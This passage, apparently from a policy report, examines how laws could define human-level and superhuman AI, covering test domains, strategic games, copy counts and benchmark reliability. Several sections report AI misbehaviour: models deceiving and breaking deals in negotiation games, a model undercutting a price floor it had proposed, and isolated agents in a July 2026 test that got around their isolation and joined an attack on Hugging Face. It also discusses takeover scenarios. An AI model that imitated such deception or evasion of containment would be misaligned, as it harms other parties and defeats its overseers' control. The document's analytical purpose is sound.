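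People also become more capable as their tools improve. Genewein and colleagues limit their hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010, since experts with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence and let it do the work. Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same tools, but they point out that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching once anyone may use the internet. Morris and colleagues say the choice depends on the task, and that a self-driving car might usefully be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. A statute that compares machines with people needs to specify which year's tools those people may use. Otherwise, the standard that new AI must meet will rise as workers use existing AI to do more.

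### How many tasks make a machine general?

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. The protein-folding program AlphaFold outperforms the world's top scientists, but only at one task, so Morris and colleagues classify it as narrow. A general system must handle a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but it doesn't need a body. As of September 2023, they rated ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at most other tasks, and therefore Emerging overall.

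They call the share of tasks a system must master an open research question. They require a given level of performance at "most" tasks, and for practical purposes would accept a system that passes the majority of a future test suite. But they also expect the right share to be very high, though probably below 100%. On a list of 100 tasks, the threshold could therefore be anywhere from 51 to 99.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several grades of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts their objection that the earlier framework classes systems as either narrow or general. Grades better describe a system between the two, but a ban still needs a single cut-off, so lawmakers would have to pick one of the grades.

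The count also depends on how finely someone divides the tasks. A machine that passes nine of ten domains has passed most of them, but if a drafter splits the failed domain into ten tasks and leaves the others whole, the same machine passes 9 of 19, less than half. Aguilera Briones therefore wants the list fixed before anyone sees a candidate's results, because a company that chooses the tasks can largely determine whether its machine passes.

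### Ten domains from a theory of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "well-educated adult" and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory in psychology, which grew out of a century of mental testing. Psychologists gave people many different tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which scores rise and fall together, to sort abilities into three layers. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory are in the middle, and dozens of narrow skills are at the bottom.

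The theory does not require ten domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one standard version, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. Reynolds (2025) writes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that the theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, which doubles their share of the total.

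Each domain is worth 10 points. A tester might ask the system to find the rule behind a pattern, recall a story from the day before, or copy as much text as it can in a minute. Anyone can grade the answers by hand. The table shows the points for two OpenAI models, both since superseded, next to alternative weights that Reynolds offers as an illustration.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023), out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 | Weight in Reynolds (%) |
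|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 100 |

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gives an earlier figure of 58 for GPT-5. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but could not retain new information from one session to the next. Users got around this by giving it long documents each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which one strength makes up for a missing ability and the system looks more general than it is.

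Only a score of 100 counts as AGI, so a system must have everything on the list. Lower totals measure progress towards that point. If a legislature set the legal threshold at 90, for example, a system could meet it without having everything on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage at all, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

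They also concede that other weights would be reasonable. The domains have equal weights, but the tasks within them do not. Planning a journey under constraints earns one point, as does drawing circles quickly with a mouse, while finding the rules behind patterns earns four.

Reynolds objects that equal weights treat a system that cannot remember like one that is merely slow, although a slow system can still learn. The alternative weights, which are based partly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, don't fix the problem. They raise GPT-5's total in the table from 57 to about 64, because they give memory storage only 7% and favor knowledge and mathematics, at which GPT-5 was already good.

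Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores because a sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives an uneven profile a much lower result, and reduces GPT-5's score from 58 to 16. The 16 depends partly on the tiny positive number Fourati substitutes for zeros, since a single zero would make the whole mean zero. A number a hundred times larger would have given GPT-5 about 25.

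### Does a theory of people fit machines?

People's mental abilities tend to go together. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also reason and remember fairly well, so a few tests reveal a good deal about untested abilities. GPT-5 doesn't fit this pattern. No one could have predicted from its mathematics marks that it would score zero on storing memories, and a tester who skipped the memory tasks would have badly misjudged it. Morris and colleagues had already cautioned that tests designed for people need checking before anyone uses them on computers.

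The theory may also leave out things that matter. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, complains that it sidelines empathy, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe). Hendrycks and colleagues do test theory of mind, but it is worth only 2 points out of 100. Metacognition and social cognition are two of the ten faculties on Burnell and colleagues' list, though they admit that good tests for both are scarce. They also mention abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world by lidar, which a list of human abilities does not count.

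The AI researcher François Chollet raised a deeper objection in 2019. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, he argued that benchmark scores measure skill rather than intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He would instead measure how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar task. This distinction is important to scientists but matters less for a law about weapons or hacking, since a skill does the same damage however much training data it took.

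One clear advantage of the human theory is that it leads testers to check basic abilities. Benchmarks of hard problems would have shown GPT-5 improving quickly, but would not have exposed its inability to retain new information.

### Paid work, cost and speed

OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work" compares a machine with the people who now do a job, rather than relying on psychological tests. Legislators care about this kind of ability because machines that could do most jobs would upend the labour market, whatever they scored on a test of mental rotation.

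Such a definition leaves out abilities with no clear price. Another problem, according to Morris and colleagues, is that a system may have to be in use before anyone can observe its economic value. They prefer to ask what the system could do. The choice matters in law because, if the threshold depends on actual use, a ban can help keep AI below it. If a country bans AI doctors, for example, such a measure will show little valuable medical work by AI, however good the machines become.

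Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI, which concerns human-level thinking, from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Either could come first. A machine with a perfect score for thinking might lack the specialized knowledge a trade requires, and one with poor memory might still do a great deal of paid work.

The list of valuable work also changes. When machines make a service cheap, it shrinks as a share of the economy, and the tasks that still need people make up a larger share. A machine could therefore keep improving without ever being able to do "most" of the valuable work. Aguilera Briones reports that some forecasters avoid this problem by asking whether AI could automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, even if employers have not adopted it.

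Definitions that include cost are usually those based on work. Expert surveys have asked when unaided machines will do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers. In the results that Aguilera Briones cites, the median answer was 2047, compared with 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts predate the advances of 2026. The 69-year gap is still remarkable, because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.

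A trigger without a cost limit would cover a system that matches a lawyer but costs a million dollars per contract. With a limit, a model that was legal can cross the threshold and become banned without any change to it, because computing has become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall by a factor of at least four a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

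Speed raises similar difficulties. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed for every ability but leave it off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed one of their ten domains, so running a system on a faster computer can bring it closer to AGI.

### One weak domain

Imagine a system that scores at the 99th percentile of adults in nine domains and at the 5th in the tenth. Its average is

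(9 × 99 + 5) / 10 = 89.6.

By contrast, an even system would score at the 60th percentile in all ten, like a person slightly better than average at everything.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 80 | Passes (89.6) | Fails (60) |
| Geometric mean of at least 80 | Fails (73.4) | Fails (60) |
| Median or better in most domains | Passes (9 of 10) | Passes (10 of 10) |
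| Median or better in every domain | Fails | Passes |

The average and the every-domain rule lead to opposite conclusions about both systems, even though everyone agrees about the test results. The average has another flaw because percentiles are only ranks. It treats a rise from the 50th to the 60th percentile as equal to one from the 89th to the 99th, though the first may take a little practice and the second a rare gift.

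The every-domain rule is so strict that most people would fail it. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would pass. Some proposals are stricter still. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a threshold for each family of abilities and counts only the system's worst result within each family, so one bad test result is enough to fail.

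Such a rule is also easy for developers to avoid. If the tenth domain is hearing, a company can stay below the threshold by leaving out audio input, which would hardly reduce what the system can do at a keyboard. The wording in S. 2938 about easy modification would help here, since adding speech recognition may be simple, but it would help less if the missing ability were long-term memory and nobody knew how to add it.

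Whether the uneven system should meet the threshold depends on the law's purpose. Fourati argues convincingly that a machine with a crippling weakness is not generally intelligent. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks has little reason to ignore a system that reasons better than 99% of adults just because it can't follow a tune. Morris and colleagues note that unevenness can itself make a system dangerous, for example if it masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. A rule that required a system to match people in every domain would not cover that one until its ethical reasoning had caught up.

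### Filling the blanks in a statute

A law that requires developers to submit to testing can use a loose rule, such as reaching the median in any five of ten domains, because a false alarm does little harm. A law on job losses needs to compare the machine with professionals and set a cost limit. If the concern is a particular danger, the drafters should name the ability that creates it and set a threshold for that ability alone, since averaging it with other abilities would obscure it. A rule that covers every domain suits a purpose for which full generality matters, such as a contract that takes effect when a company has built a complete substitute for a human mind.

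A fully specified clause might cover any system that scores at or above the median of a sample of adults with a secondary education in at least eight of ten listed domains. The system and the sample would get the same instructions and tools, and the system's work could cost no more than ten times a person's. This is much longer than "human-level", and legislators would fight over each number. Both the uneven system and the even one pass if they are cheap enough. If the sample were working professionals instead, the same two systems might both fail.

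The task list is the hardest part to write into law. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to, because nobody can list in advance everything a general intelligence could do. A developer facing prison would want a fixed list. As a workable compromise, Aguilera Briones suggests publishing the threshold in advance, recording every change, and applying changes only to later cases. A model that was legal under the March list would then stay legal in June, even if testers had since thought of a task that would have put it over the threshold.

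## What counts as superhuman strategy or superhuman scale?

People who fear superhuman AI mostly worry that it will outmanoeuvre its opponents, or that a company will run so many fast copies of it that no human institution can keep up. A law aimed at either danger needs a way to recognise it. Strategic ability is hard to measure outside games. Copies are easy to count, but the count can greatly exaggerate how much work they would get done.

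### Why a poker player has a score and a politician doesn't

Strategic reasoning means planning against others who are also planning. A general planning an attack has to expect the enemy to change position if they learn of it, whereas an engineer designing a bridge can assume the river won't react to the design.

Closed games make this skill measurable because the rules are fixed, everyone agrees who won, and the players can start again. In two-player poker, whatever one player wins the other loses, so in theory there is also an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Programs called solvers approximate this strategy. Libratus, one such solver, beat top professionals in 2017. It needed more than 15 million core-hours of computation, according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026). *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the professionals left the match intending to make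 unusually large bets more often, as the program had, so its win probably raised the standard of human play.

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics, because its seven players negotiate alliances that they are free to break. Meta's program Cicero reached human level at it in 2022. But in a game with more than two players, no strategy protects a player from the others if they join forces, so a score measures performance against particular opponents. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) describes early tests in which OpenAI's o1 did much worse at Diplomacy when the players could negotiate.

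Games also let testers cancel out luck by repetition. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had each pair of AI models play 20,000 hands of poker, with every sequence of cards dealt twice and the seats swapped the second time. Elections can't be repeated this way. If a political adviser won 60% of evenly matched contests, it would take about 200 contests to have a good chance of telling that adviser from a coin toss. With one national election every four years, the test would last 800 years, and the voters and parties would change during it.

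People may not agree on what counts as good strategy in war. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a simulated nuclear crisis in which three language models played opposing leaders. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, and threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. Whether that is bad strategy depends on how someone weighs a concession against a small chance of catastrophe. People can't tell how large that chance was from the fact that a crisis ended well.

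### Language models at the table

A model's skill at one game is a poor guide to its skill at another. In the Game Arena tournaments, which used the leading models of February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and was in the top tier at Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion, but it lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won by a wide margin. A law that tested strategy with a single game would therefore pick out a different model depending on the game. The tournaments had no human players, so their results don't show how any model compares with people.

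General-purpose models are still much weaker at poker than specialised programs. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Li et al., 2026) tested them against GTO Wizard, a program it describes as superhuman. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 lost 0.132 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) a hand. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.204, and in one hand it reported holding a king and a queen when it had a seven and a four.

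Li and colleagues then gave the models guidance written by expert players, which sorted each situation into a type and narrowed the choice to reasonable moves. GPT-5.5's loss fell to 0.057 and Claude's to 0.080, with no change to either model. These figures don't show whether the models play at human level, because most people would also lose to a superhuman program.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did include people. It introduces a four-player game of conquest in which each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions of a map. Players can talk in private and make deals, but nothing enforces the deals. Forty Berkeley students and faculty members played a total of 82 games, each against three AI opponents. AI players then played from the same 82 starting positions.

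| Player | Share of games won |
|---|---|
| People | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% |
| Mixed group of six AI models | 22.0% |

Chance would give 25%. The best model did about as well as the human players, but 82 games are too few to rule out a gap of ten percentage points in either direction. The human players were also amateurs who had received the rules but no tactical advice, and professional negotiators might have done better.

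The people bargained harder than the models. They promised to send an opponent troops in about 6% of deals, compared with 38% for the mixed group of models, and they kept fewer of their agreements than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. But the models' private reasoning suggests that the mixed group sent deceptive messages in 20% of negotiations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31%. When the researchers told models to deceive where necessary, their win rate in a larger set of games rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. That increase is about half the gap between the models and the human players, although the human figure comes from the smaller set of games.

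Other bargaining studies also find that language models concede easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people, language models and statistical agents traded under the same conditions. The language models accepted most offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the statistical agents often refused offers. Total gains could still look similar, so a test that recorded only the final result would have missed these differences. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier work in which people exploited AI negotiators through persistence and misleading prompts.

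There is least research on the contests that most resemble a struggle for power. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. It found none on contests in which every side spends resources but only one wins, the kind economists use to model lobbying and arms races.

### Running a company for 500 days

Simulated businesses test whether an AI system can keep to a strategy over a long period. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts a model in charge of a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers. For 500 simulated days, the model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It has to infer how satisfied its customers are from cancellations and complaints. Meanwhile, competitors improve and tastes change.

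Most models went bankrupt. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than they started with, and none did as well as a simple program that followed fixed rules. Shi, Li and colleagues' *AutoVend* (2026) simulates 20 vending machines for 180 days, and four of the five models in it also did worse than a rule-based program. These results date from mid-2026 and autumn 2026, and newer models may do better.

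Neither study reports how people would have done. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), a separate test of how models reallocate a company's resources, lists a comparison with business students or executives as future work. The closest thing to a human standard is from a vending-machine simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate, calculated rather than measured from human players, that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in a year.

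In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported a version in which three models competed on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it, a small example of strategic behaviour that didn't need a prompt for each move. The $63,000 estimate doesn't apply directly to this version because competition lowers prices.

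A company's profit is also a poor measure of strategy when its rivals adapt. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) put eight AI-run companies in one market and replaced one manager at a time to see what changed for the others. Of 56 possible effects of one manager on another, only four were relatively stable, so a manager who ruins competitors in one market may not harm them in another. *Business Arena* (2026) describes the underlying trade-off: real markets have hidden information and no single correct course of action, but a simulation simple enough to score leaves out much of what makes business difficult.

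### From winning games to taking power

The Sanders–Casar bill covers systems able to disempower humanity, and these studies test only parts of that ability. They suggest that by early 2026 the best models could bargain and deceive about as well as educated amateurs in a short game, and that in mid-2026 most could not keep a small simulated company solvent. A system with those limits would probably struggle to sustain a long campaign against governments trying to stop it.

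But a takeover need not resemble any of these games. A machine that negotiates badly might still be able to disable a power grid. People might also hand over control voluntarily. *LLM Information Fiduciaries* describes an experiment in which more than 200 participants preferred an AI adviser that left decisions to them, but got better results when the AI negotiated in their place. Businesses and ministries under pressure will notice the better results. If they delegate enough decisions, a system could acquire a great deal of power even if it were a mediocre strategist.

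Success therefore deserves more weight than failure. If a model repeatedly defeated experienced human teams in realistic exercises, with unfamiliar rules and several kinds of opponent, a regulator would have strong grounds for treating its strategy as superhuman. A model that failed might only have lacked the right instructions, as the poker experiment shows. A law could use such exercises to trigger closer supervision, but passing them would not prove that the model is safe.

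### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made room for the groups that his early definition had excluded. He distinguished three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together.
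- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

Under the definition that the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from Bostrom's book, a group qualifies only if it vastly outstrips "any current cognitive system" across many very general fields. Those systems include human organisations, so a set of chatbots that outperforms one clever person would not qualify. Bostrom also argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so a law that covers only quality superintelligence might delay it without preventing it.

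Speed and the number of copies matter in law because they can turn an ordinary ability into an extraordinary one. A model as good as a competent programmer is no threat to the software industry if a single copy runs at human speed, but it may be a threat if a company runs a million copies. A test that compares one copy with one person gives the same result in both cases.

### Ten thousand copies at work

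Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model with the ability of a skilled professional. Each works ten times as fast as a person and never stops. In 24 hours, one copy does 240 hours of human work, or 30 eight-hour person-days. Together the copies supply

10,000 × 10 × 24 / 8 = 300,000 person-days a day.

That is as much labour as 300,000 employees provide, and published estimates of what a leading company could run are far higher. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimate that OpenAI could deploy tens of millions of digital workers, but only for a narrow set of tasks. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. By the same arithmetic, those copies would supply 150 million person-days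 of labour a day.

Labour is not the same as progress, because some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction *s* of a project must happen in sequence and *n* workers share the rest perfectly, the project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When *s* is 5%, the factor cannot exceed 20, no matter how many workers join. Faster workers are a separate advantage, because they also finish the sequential steps sooner.

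A hypothetical project needs 6,000 person-days of work, 300 of which must be done in sequence. The table shows how long copies of an AI would take to finish it if each did 30 person-days of work a day.

| Copies | If all the work could be divided | If 5% must happen in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 20 | 10 days | 19.5 days |
| 100 | 2 days | 11.9 days |
| 10,000 | 29 minutes | 10 days |

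Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 saves less than two days. The 10,000 copies finish the divisible work in under half an hour, and then one copy spends ten days on the sequential part while the others have almost nothing to do. Ten days is still very fast for a project that would take one person 24 years of ordinary working days. But if the sequential part consists of waiting for cells to grow or a court to rule, faster thinking doesn't help either, and the project takes 300 days.

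Coordination also requires extra computation. Based on the call counts in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), ten AI agents that debate for three rounds at every step need about 30 times as many calls to a model as one agent working alone. Copies of a single model may also share blind spots, whereas human groups often benefit from differences in knowledge and approach. However, software agents can exchange information far faster than people can, and a coordinating agent could in principle deal directly with every other agent, without layers of managers.

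The same arithmetic applies to the demanding definition by Genewein and colleagues, which requires a superintelligence to do better in one year than tens of thousands of experts do in ten. If that means 30,000 experts, they put in 300,000 years of work. The 10,000 copies can supply that much labour in a year, although none is better than a single professional. Whether they would meet the definition depends on how well the problem can be divided, so they might meet it for software testing but not for a proof in which each step builds on the last.

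A law could set a threshold in person-days, for example by requiring a report from anyone whose AI does more than 100,000 person-days of professional-level work per day. Regulators could estimate this amount from computing capacity and the AI's measured speed. However, a company can cross the threshold by renting servers and drop below it days later by giving them up. That is tolerable for a reporting duty, but it makes a ban hard to enforce because the model stays the same.

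### The model, the product or the group

The simplest thing to designate is the model, because it is a fixed set of numbers with a known developer and officials can test it before release. S. 2938 comes close to designating the model by counting the operations used in training. That count stays the same however many copies run and whatever tools, memory or instructions someone adds later.

Assessing the product built on a model, rather than the model alone, comes closer to assessing what acts in the world. Poker guidance more than halved GPT-5.5's losses, so the model arguably needs separate assessments with and without the guidance. But thousands of businesses may build on one model and change their instructions weekly, and many couldn't afford the tests. Lawmakers must also decide whether the customer or the developer has broken the law if a customer's additions push a product over the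 threshold.

Neither choice covers abilities that arise only when agents work together. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of lesser agents with complementary skills. In its example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Together they can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The economic case for such groups is that a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks, so businesses have little reason to pay for the most capable model every time.

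A patchwork "may lack a clear moment of arrival", which is a problem for any law that depends on one. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks no single member can, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. Because the change may be gradual, they would follow trends as well as thresholds. It could also be sudden, if someone introduced a better coordinating agent into an existing network.

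An incident in July 2026 gave some support to the idea that groups of AI agents need separate attention. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Some took charge of assigning work. Others risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the rest, and the group reached milestones that no member could have reached alone. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

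The group was not a patchwork AGI, since its achievements were in one field. But it had no designer, included more than one model and formed within hours. An official who had tested each agent separately would have missed what they could do together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also describes this gap between checking agents and checking systems. To find out afterwards, METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, because there was too much material for people to read.

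A rule for groups can easily cover too much. Any large company whose staff use AI can already do things that no single member can, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably makes the idea trivial. They would still count a mixed group, in a weaker sense, if the machines set the goals and people performed only narrow tasks. A statute could use that condition, but officials would then have to establish who really set the goals, which may be unclear when a manager approves whatever plan the software proposes.

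It is also hard to say where one agent ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, points out that agents can copy, split, merge and swarm, and that even a "single" agent is often several instances based on different models. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which sorts the agents themselves into lasting units. Thin identity is enough for most purposes of a capability trigger. Developers would be responsible for testing their models, and whoever runs many agents together would report their number and speed and remain able to cut off their communications.

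That division of duties works best when one company controls everything, as OpenAI did in July. If the agents had belonged to a thousand customers in twenty countries, an official who recognised that the group was dangerous would still have had to find out whom to order to stop it.

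## How reliable are tests of general capability?

For research, a test is good enough if it ranks AI systems in roughly the right order. A test that triggers a legal duty must also measure the ability named in the law and separate systems that are close to the cut-off. Two competent testers must get nearly the same result, with a known margin of error, and the company being tested must have little room to influence it. A company facing a ban would hire experts to contest whether the test meets each of these requirements.

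*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" and advised policymakers to also draw on simulations and historical cases. A legislature can weigh these kinds of evidence together when deciding whether to act, but a clause that takes effect at a capability threshold needs a single result to trigger it.

### Tests that are narrower than their names

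Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines the construct validity of AI tests by reviewing 445 papers, selected from 46,114 conference papers, that introduced a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) for language models. Twenty-nine experts divided up the papers and answered the same 21 questions about each.

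About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter used only invented tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most papers could not tell whether a difference was real or due to chance.

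A test can be too narrow. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from a school mathematics competition. The competition bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model that does well may still fail with larger numbers. Tests can also measure things they shouldn't. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model that knows the answer can lose marks by getting the format wrong.

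The percentages are approximate, because two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem persists. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's general index of capability, so an official who saw only the index would have treated them as equals. On the work tasks, which people graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

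### METR's time horizon

METR has tried to express capability in a unit anyone can understand. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it for tasks in software and AI research.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so that one very slow person doesn't distort the result. A model then attempts each task six times, and a program grades the results.

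Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero and the horizon is *t* = 2^(α/β). When *p* is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β were 0.7, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about half an hour. A law that applied to models able to do "one-hour tasks" would therefore need to specify the required success rate.

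The result measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work unattended. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success can also be far from 50% on individual tasks near its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

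Horizons have grown very quickly. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that they doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

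This measure still covers mostly technical work with answers that a program can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The time people take to do a task may be the wrong unit for some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which it poorly predicted AI success at understanding videos and at a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

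The November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI tests and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the usual charts greatly overstate what AI can do at work. It compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures from inside two companies, and finds the METR-style horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap probably comes from the method. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from scores on Epoch's index, and METR's tasks suit a newcomer to the project, whereas much of a company's work depends on knowing its history. But even a gap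 a tenth as large would matter in law, because a model could pass a threshold of one working day on METR's tasks and fall far short of it in an office.

### The people in the comparison

A human-level threshold depends on reliable measurements of human performance. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of tests in which models answer questions about images, audited 101 benchmark reports and found that only 49 gave any human baseline. Of those 49, one stated a time limit for the people tested, and one stated their screen resolution. When a report omits the time limit, readers can't tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes to look at an image, and that difference could easily decide whether a model outperforms them.

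*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, would require a developer that uses a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them and what resources they could use. A developer without a baseline would have to explain why. These requirements are modest, and a statute could adopt them almost word for word.

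METR documents its human baselines far better than most, but they are still a weak point. About four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks in the set that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, too few people succeeded or the times were otherwise unusable, so METR used a time supplied by an expert instead.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how much such problems matter. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%, presumably because counting only the people who solved a task makes it look easier than it is. In an earlier note, METR (2026) found that noise in the human times may instead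 inflate the best models' horizons. Correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

The doubling time is much more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that lengthens all horizons by the same factor does not affect their growth rate. This is reassuring for forecasters, who care mainly about the trend, but a legal cut-off depends on the lengths.

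### How tests wear out

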